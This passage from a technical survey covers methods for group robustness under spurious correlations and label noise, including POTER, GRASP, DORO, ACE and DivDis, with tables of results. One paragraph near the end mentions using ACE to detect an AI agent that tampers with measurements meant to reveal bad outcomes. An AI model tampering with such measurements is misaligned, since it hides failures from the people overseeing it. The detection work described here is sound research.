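The solution also gives each training image a dual potential *f<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how much the total transport cost would rise if that image held slightly more sand. Only differences between potentials matter. A high potential means that the image is far from the reference images or that there are too many similar images for the same holes.

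In a toy example, five training images are labelled "waterbird". One shows a waterbird on land, three show waterbirds on water, and the last shows a mislabelled landbird on land. Changing the background moves an image 2 units in feature space, and changing the type of bird moves it 3 units in another direction. The reference set has one waterbird on land and one on water, and each must receive half of the total weight from the training images.

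| Training image | Cost to reference on land | Cost to reference on water | Potential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 4 | −4 | 45% |
| Waterbird on water (each of three) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Mislabelled landbird on land | 9 | 13 | 5 | 5% |

The three waterbirds on water hold 60% of the sand, but the matching hole takes only 50%. The rest must go to the other hole, which makes their potential higher than that of the single waterbird on land. The mislabelled landbird is far from both holes, so its potential is the highest. POTER converts the potentials to weights by

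$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The table uses τ = 4. Equal weights would be 20% each.

The competition for holes matters because the distance to the nearest reference image is zero for all four real waterbirds in the example. When Jo and colleagues replaced the potentials with distances to the nearest reference images, WGA on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

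POTER solves a separate transport problem for each recorded class. Otherwise, a waterbird on water could be matched easily to a reference landbird on water because they share a background, and this common type of image would get a high weight. POTER then gives the classes equal total weight, caps the largest weights and trains one network on the weighted images. On the original CelebA labels, images of blond men get 12.7 times the uniform weight on average, which works out to 11% of the total weight, up from 0.9%.

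The method needs group labels on validation data, both to build the reference set and to choose the settings and final model by WGA.

### POTER under symmetric noise

Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at random and kept the validation set clean. POTER had the following WGA.

| Dataset | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
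| CelebA | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| CivilComments | 71.0% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

At 30% noise, POTER is 16.4 points ahead of kNN-RAD on Waterbirds and 8 points ahead on CelebA. On CivilComments, where class balance matters most, POTER, kNN-RAD and AFR are within half a point of each other. END is behind POTER by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA at 30% noise, and by about 8 points on both without added noise.

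POTER's lead over kNN-RAD may come partly from the features it uses. POTER measures distances with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which was not trained on the noisy labels, while kNN-RAD in this test used features learned from them. When Stromberg and colleagues gave kNN-RAD features learned from clean labels, its WGA at 30% noise was slightly higher than POTER's on both datasets. A fair comparison would use the same features for both methods.

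The noise tests also leave out deep feature reweighting, which could use the same clean validation images.

### Noise concentrated in minority groups

In another test, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups: landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. The noise rate is the share of wrong labels within those groups, so even a rate of 60% affects only about 144 of the 4,795 training labels in Waterbirds (3%) and 832 of the 162,770 in CelebA (0.5%).

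| Dataset | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kNN-RAD | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| | POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA | kNN-RAD | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| | POTER | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

When 60% of the landbirds on water are labelled "waterbird", a neighbour vote within that group gives the wrong answer and can replace correct labels with wrong ones. Looking for high losses doesn't expose these errors either, because a biased model predicts "waterbird" for birds on water, which matches the wrong label.

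POTER can recognise this kind of error relatively easily. The reference set in this test contains only the minority groups, so POTER compares a landbird on water labelled "waterbird" with waterbirds on land. Both the bird and the background differ, which in the toy example would give a cost of 13, higher than for any other image.

For symmetric noise, Jo and colleagues used a different reference set in which each class had equal numbers of examples that follow the correlation and examples that contradict it. The results therefore don't show how a single version of POTER handles both kinds of noise. Someone who doesn't know which kind of noise a dataset has would need to try both versions on the validation set.

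### How good must the reference set be?

Jo and colleagues varied the reference set on Waterbirds, without adding noise to the training labels.

| Reference set | WGA |
|---|---|
| Standard, 599 images | 90.9% |
| A quarter of these images | 91.1% |
| A tenth, about 60 images | 89.8% |
| Standard, 10% wrong class labels | 87.9% |
| Standard, 20% wrong class labels | 85.7% |
| Standard, 30% wrong class labels | 82.5% |
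| Whole validation set, no group labels | 89.3% |

When 30% of the reference labels are wrong, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" show landbirds, because landbirds are much more common in the set. A drop of 8 points is therefore surprisingly small.

The result with 60 images relied on more than 60 group labels, because only the reference set shrank and the final model was still chosen by validation WGA. The version without group labels chose its model by average accuracy, so it needed none. But the Waterbirds validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. In CelebA's validation set, only about 6% of the blond people are men, so using the whole set as the reference would largely reproduce the imbalance that POTER is meant to correct.

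### Clustering gradients

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, try to recover the groups and discard wrong labels in one step. Their method, GRASP, represents each example by the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which the example pushes the model's parameters. For a two-class linear classifier with labels 0 and 1, the gradient is

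$$(\hat p-y)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

where *p̂* is the predicted probability of class 1. Correctly classified examples have gradients close to zero, while misclassified ones keep most of their features. GRASP clusters the gradients within each class using DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers. It discards the outliers and runs Group DRO on the clusters. GRASP still uses the size of the error, but it also uses the features, so two examples with the same loss can end up in different clusters.

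Zeng and colleagues tested GRASP on Waterbirds with 2% of the class labels flipped and another 3% of the images blurred or otherwise altered. They measured how well the clusters matched the true groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. GRASP scored 0.75 both with and without these errors, and GEORGE, which clusters features, scored 0.26 with them. On an artificial dataset, flipping 5% of the labels left GRASP's WGA at 80% but lowered ERM's from 67% to 53%.

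Better groups didn't reliably produce a better classifier. On the altered Waterbirds data, EIIL's groups were hardly better than chance, but its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for GRASP. The GRASP figure is doubtful because the paper reports exactly the same worst-group and average accuracies for GRASP on CivilComments, which suggests a copying error. On the unaltered data, GRASP, which used no group labels even for tuning, scored 68.5%, while Group DRO with true groups scored 86.7%.

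### DORO and Q-Diversity

DORO still relies on the loss but skips the very highest values. Zhai and colleagues prove a limit on its worst-group loss under contamination:

$$R_{\max}\;\le\;\max\left\{3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

Here CVaR<sub>α,ε</sub> is the loss that DORO minimises, α is the smallest group's share of the data, ε is the fraction of outliers, and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. For blond men, with α = 0.0085 and ε = 0.005, the second term is about 25σ, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

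Zhai and colleagues didn't test DORO on data with flipped labels, but Zeng and colleagues ran it on their altered Waterbirds data. Tuned without group labels, it reached a WGA of 66.4%, compared with 52.5% for ERM. On the unaltered data, DORO scored 58.9%, slightly below ERM.

*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces Q-Diversity, which trains a second network to assign each text to a majority or a minority group. The two networks train in turn. The assigner learns from the classifier's loss on each group, and the classifier trains on the group with the higher loss. A penalty keeps the class proportions in both groups close to those of the whole dataset, which prevents the assigner from simply splitting the data by class. Q-Diversity also creates new training examples by blending pairs in which at least one example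 comes from the inferred minority.

Q-Diversity, which used no group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on MultiNLI and 73.5% on CivilComments, higher than Group DRO in the same comparison. These results are on the original labels, so they don't measure its resistance to label noise. Mislabelled examples could still end up in the inferred minority, because the classifier's losses guide the assigner.

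### When rare and wrong look the same

Each method needs rare examples and wrong labels to differ in some measurable way.

| Method | Rare examples must | Wrong labels must | Likely confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | Make the model uncertain | Be no more common among uncertain examples | Unclear images that annotators also get wrong |
| POTER | Resemble trusted images of their class | Lie far from those images | Wrong labels on images with the same background as the trusted ones |
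| GRASP | Form dense clusters | Be isolated | Many similar images with the same wrong label |
| DORO | Have high losses, but not the highest | Have the highest losses | Minority examples that the model gets confidently wrong |
| Q-Diversity | Form a group with high loss and normal class proportions | Not fit such a group | Wrong labels spread evenly over balanced classes |

END's assumption fails when label noise is concentrated in the minority group. If the model's predictions for landbirds on water are uncertain and 60% of those images have the wrong label, END still selects them, and copying them reinforces the wrong label. Oh and colleagues tested only symmetric noise on the image datasets. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on unclear images, such as faces with dark-blond hair, which could cause the same problem.

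POTER depends on features that separate the classes more strongly than the backgrounds. Suppose a different background moved an image 3 units in the toy example and a different bird only 2. The potentials would then be −9 for the waterbird on land, 0 for the waterbirds on water and −5 for the mislabelled landbird, so POTER would give the mislabelled landbird more weight than the correctly labelled waterbirds on water. ImageNet features probably avoid this on Waterbirds because ImageNet includes many kinds of birds, but they may separate classes less well in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

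GRASP can mistake mislabelled examples for a minority group at low noise rates. Flipping 2% of the Waterbirds labels would mislabel about 70 landbirds on land as waterbirds, more than the 56 actual waterbirds on land in the training set. If these 70 images have similar features, they form a separate cluster, and Group DRO would treat it as another minority group to protect.

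## When does inferring groups fail even with clean labels?

Correct class labels don't identify which of two predictive features is spurious. Just Train Twice (JTT), EIIL and most other methods that infer groups assume that the network learns the spurious feature first. When that assumption is wrong, they make the model rely less on the feature it should use.

### One dataset, two explanations

The example in *ZIN* has two features, like the shape and colour in Colored MNIST, and each of them points to one of two labels. In 10,000 images, the combinations would be:

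| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6,375 |
| Yes | No | 1,125 |
| No | Yes | 2,125 |
| No | No | 375 |

Shape predicts the correct label for 75% of the images, and colour does so for 85%. Two different processes could have produced these figures, each by mixing two batches of equal size.

| | Batch | If shape determines the label | If colour determines the label |
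|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| | 2 | 75% | 70% |
| Colour matches | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 90% | 85% |

In each process, one feature is equally reliable in both batches and the other is not. Within a batch, whether shape matches has no bearing on whether colour does. The share of images in which both match is therefore

$$0.75\times\frac{0.80+0.90}{2}=0.6375\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85\times\frac{0.80+0.70}{2}=0.6375$$

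The other three counts match in the same way. You can tell which feature is stable if you know which batch each image came from, but not from the images and labels alone, however many there are. *ZIN* proves more generally that whenever the spurious feature is related to the label, some other process would produce exactly the same data with part of that feature being genuine.

The paper also tests both versions. In the test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

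| Method | Knows the batches | Accuracy when colour is spurious | Accuracy when shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every batch. It is the only one of the four methods that did well on both datasets. EIIL assumes that whatever an ERM model relies on is spurious. The ERM model relies on colour in both datasets, so this assumption is correct for the first and badly wrong for the second.

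### What group labels add

The theorem doesn't apply to methods that tune with group labels, such as JTT and AFR, and *ZIN* treats JTT separately for this reason. In the example, the annotated attribute determines which classifier has the higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). If annotators record colour, a shape classifier is 75% accurate in every group, while a colour classifier gets 0% on the groups where colour and label disagree. If they record shape, the colour classifier gets 85% in every group and the shape classifier gets 0% on its worst. Selecting by WGA gives the right classifier in both cases, provided that the annotators recorded the attribute that really is spurious.

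Qiu and colleagues found that with only five labelled validation images from Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best result, while deep feature reweighting (DFR) did worse than ERM. But AFR beat ERM on Waterbirds at every value of γ from 0 to 30, so it needed little information from the five labels. It relied mostly on the assumption that the examples a model gets wrong belong to the minority group. Group labels would matter more on a dataset where that assumption is wrong, because they could be used to detect the error.

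Methods that use no group labels, such as GEORGE, EVaLS and uLA, lack this safeguard. Worst-class accuracy can't replace it in the example, because the colour classifier scores 85% on both classes and the shape classifier 75% on both, whichever feature is spurious. Scores based on a biased model's predictions rely on the assumption that the feature the model favours is the spurious one. The good results of these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore suggest that the assumption holds for those datasets, but it may not hold for a new one.

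*ZIN* proposes using information recorded alongside the data, such as the time or place of a photograph, which is easier to get than group labels. It learns to divide the examples into environments using only this extra variable, and searches for the division in which the model's features are least stable. The variable has to carry information about how the spurious correlation changes, so a time stamp doesn't help if the correlation is the same every year.

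### When the network learns the spurious feature later

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes and 16 groups, built to vary how early the network learns the spurious feature. In one version, the spurious feature varies little from image to image, so the network learns it quickly. In the other, it varies more and takes longer to learn, just as "a ball of any colour" is harder to learn than "a white ball". The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA), and every method had group labels for tuning.

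| Method | How it gets the training groups | Learned early | Learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Uses none | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | From mistakes | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | From early outputs | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | From an ERM model's bias | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| SSA | From a predictor trained on validation labels | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Group balancing | True labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

SPARE clusters a network's outputs after the first few epochs. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced it in the same work as the formula for how fast features gain influence.

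Group balancing with true labels did 5.5 points better on the version with the later-learned feature, so that feature isn't harder to deal with in itself. JTT did 7.7 points worse there and SPARE 4.1 points worse, probably because they inferred the groups less accurately. EIIL's score rose slightly, an exception to the pattern Joshi and colleagues describe for group inference in general, but the rise was smaller than the variation between its runs on the early version.

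This violates the assumption only mildly, since in both versions the network still learns the spurious feature before the features that define the class. JTT fell 14 points behind group balancing just because the gap between learning the two was shorter. Joshi and colleagues also report that all the methods, including those with true group labels, performed worse with more groups and classes.

### When the minority is missing

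uLA's test with missing combinations of shape and colour showed that reweighting can't make up for a minority group that is missing from the training data, even with true group labels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio as the share of examples that a classifier using the spurious feature labels correctly. At a ratio of 1, a first model that relies on the spurious feature, such as the background, makes no mistakes, so JTT's error set is empty.

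*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis, a method for this case, and tests it on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without any minority examples. DivDis needs unlabelled examples from a new setting, called the target data, where the correlation no longer holds. It first trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but make different predictions on the target data, then picks one using extra information, such as a few labelled target examples. For example, if every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, one classifier may use the bird and another the background, and a labelled target image of a landbird on water can show which one uses the bird.

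It is hard to decide how much the classifiers should disagree. DivDis trains them to make statistically independent predictions on the target data, and a similar method, D-BAT, trains them to disagree as much as possible. Suppose the target data contain 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, and ten birds are on the unusual background. A perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier disagree on ten images. Independent classifiers with evenly split predictions would disagree on about 50, and D-BAT pushes them toward disagreeing on all 100. To disagree that often, at least one classifier has to misjudge many images with the usual background.

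Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, avoid this by asking for disagreement on only some of the images. They call the share of target examples on which the features point to different classes the mix rate. Their method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on it. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) be the probabilities of "waterbird" from two classifiers. Besides the usual loss on the training labels, ACE minimises

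$$L_{\text{target}}=-\frac1k\sum_{x\in U}\Big[\log p_1(x)+\log\big(1-p_2(x)\big)\Big]-\frac1k\sum_{x\in V}\Big[\log\big(1-p_1(x)\big)+\log p_2(x)\Big]$$

*U* contains the *k* target images with the highest *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>), where the first classifier leans most towards waterbird and the second towards landbird. *V* contains the *k* images with the strongest opposite disagreement. With a limit of 10% and 100 images, *k* is 5. Two classifiers always differ a little by chance, and the loss makes them disagree confidently on the images where they differ most. ACE chooses *U* and *V* again for every batch and gradually raises the limit from zero.

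With ACE, the correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible loss if the limit is no higher than the true mix rate. The same holds for DivDis only if the features are unrelated in the target data, and for D-BAT only if they always conflict. Average results over six datasets with complete correlations fit these conditions. ACE with a limit of 10% was best when the mix rate was 10%, and ACE with a limit of 50% was best at mix rates of 50% or more but did poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. These comparisons used test labels to decide which classifier matched which feature, so they assume the second stage makes no errors.

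That second stage may need very few labels, and class labels are enough. When two classifiers disagree about a two-class image, exactly one of them is right. If the bird classifier is right on 90% of such images, choosing the classifier that is right on most of five labelled ones selects the bird classifier 99% of the time. The labels provide information that *ZIN* shows is missing from the training data.

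ACE also needs a value for the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several limits and keeping the highest one that doesn't clearly worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on real ones, but they used the true mix rates to set the cut-off. The classifiers can also satisfy the loss by disagreeing about something irrelevant, as long as both fit the training labels.

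On the ordinary Waterbirds data, which has some minority examples, ACE reached a WGA of 70.9% with a limit of 50% and 53.9% with a limit of 10%. DivDis reached 67.7%, D-BAT 33.1% and ERM 51.1%. The published score for JTT, a reweighting method, is 86.7%. The networks and training differ, but these results give no reason to replace reweighting with ACE when minority examples are available.

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a task where a complete correlation arises naturally: detecting when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements that are supposed to reveal a bad outcome. Good measurements always mean a good outcome in the trusted data, but about 10% of the apparently good outcomes in the untrusted data are fake. ACE did not use the untrusted measurements that methods specialised for this task rely on. It came within one point of the best specialised method on one dataset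 and fell behind it on another.

### When there are several spurious attributes

Le and colleagues found that the features of a standard hair-colour model for CelebA also group people by gender, age and whether they have a beard, although the model never saw those labels. K-means clusters matched the attributes closely. These three binary attributes and two hair colours make 16 groups. A method that divides each class into only two parts can't represent them all, and a part that looks like a minority group may mix several groups.

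Le and colleagues' method, PRUSC, clusters the features without trying to name the attributes. It then switches off some of the network's connections, chosen so that images of the same class move closer together and clusters that probably reflect spurious attributes break up. It needs no group labels in training or validation. They report that it improved results more than the methods they compared it with on all the attributes they considered.

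Correcting for one attribute can also make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found this even in methods designed to combat shortcuts, and found that large pretrained vision models also struggle when the data contains several shortcuts.

### When the groups follow the wrong attribute

The group a model does badly on may not be the right group to balance. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex, but balancing the data by sex didn't help. The model was relying on chest drains and heart monitor wires, which were unevenly distributed between men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the gap disappeared.

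Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation in four datasets. In their CelebA version, gender is the spurious attribute for hair colour, and smiling has no direct link to hair colour. The correlation between gender and hair colour holds for 95% of people with one value of the smiling attribute and 80% of those with the other, so a model that relies on gender is less accurate on the second set. Someone who saw this gap might conclude that the data need balancing by smiling.

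They trained Group DRO and a resampling method with different groups, then measured accuracy for each value of the second attribute. The table averages the results over both methods and all four datasets.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
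| Spurious attribute and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and class | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by the attribute with the visible gap did no better than balancing random groups, but balancing by the spurious attribute halved the gap. The harm from poorly chosen groups is small in these averages but larger in some individual cases. The choice of groups could raise the overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) by more than 0.07 or lower it by as much as 0.08.

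The reason is that balancing changes only how much weight each group has, and leaves the mixture inside it alone. The correlation holds for 95% of one smiling group and 80% of the other, so no weighting of the two can bring it below 80%. Alloula and colleagues measured how far each balanced training set remains from one in which all eight combinations of class and attributes are equally common. Their figures correspond to

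$$D=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}\ln\frac{1}{8\,p_j}$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of combination *j* after balancing. *D* is 0.527 for the original data and doesn't change with balancing by the second attribute. It falls to 0.113 with groups based on the spurious attribute and class, and to zero with groups based on all three. Across the groupings, a lower *D* went with a higher AUC, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in strength.

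The remaining 0.113 shows how a classifier can still use a second shortcut after the first is removed. Once the data is balanced by gender and hair colour, gender alone doesn't predict hair colour. But the same shares imply that a classifier combining gender with smiling could still get about 67% of the balanced training data right without looking at the hair.

The choice of groups affects JTT through its tuning. On chest X-rays, JTT's AUC was 0.791 when Alloula and colleagues selected the model using groups based on class and the spurious attribute, and 0.695 when they used groups based on the spurious attribute alone. ERM scored 0.740. Several groupings gave identical scores because they led to the same trained model, so these figures reflect a choice among only a few candidates. On CelebA, the choice of groups made almost no difference to JTT.

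Alloula and colleagues advise against mitigation when nobody knows whether the available attributes are related to the bias. Qiu and colleagues are less cautious about AFR, which stayed within about two points of ERM on ordinary object photographs and tissue images, where they had identified no spurious feature. The two results are compatible because balancing by an unrelated attribute and upweighting mistakes change the data in different ways, but two datasets aren't much evidence that AFR is harmless.

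### When there are too few examples to find or check the groups

Inferred groups can also follow the wrong attribute. Delzer and Bender tested this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters a model's heatmaps much as ExMap does. Each dataset, except for a small collection of ovarian follicle images, had 1,000 images for training and validation and a correlation that held for 98% of the examples in at least one class. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images.

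SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial squares with a light or dark background. On smiling and unsmiling faces with an added watermark of varying strength, it put 30 images in one minority group, and only 20% of them belonged there. In the usual CelebA task, it didn't find gender and often grouped the faces by background colour. In tissue images from two hospitals, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to outline clusters by hand, and even the successful groupings relied on people who knew what they were looking for.

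The table compares the effect of true and inferred groups on two correction methods. It gives accuracy averaged equally over the four groups.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR, true groups | DFR, SpRAy | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Squares, one minority group | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 77.1% | 76.8% |
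| Smiling, with watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| Tissue images | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% |

Delzer and Bender also tested two methods that suppress the spurious feature inside the network. Across all four methods, inferred groups lowered accuracy in 14 of 20 comparisons, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one. The average loss was 2.8 points. DFR's task was unusually hard on most of these datasets because it had to refit the last layer on 32 images already used to train the network.

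The five improvements are probably due to chance in model selection. On the first version of Squares, the inferred labels were nearly identical to the true ones, yet the WGA of one method rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the four-group average by 12.5 points. A model that is right on half of a minority group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, while a model that is right on 80% of the group has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong. Perfect group labels can't fix this, because there are too few validation images.

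The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses no group labels. It edits each image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label, adding examples of the missing minority group. The method had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests, and raised it from 51.1% to 94.5% on the first version of Squares. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these tests it was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, so it supplied the knowledge that the biased training set lacked.
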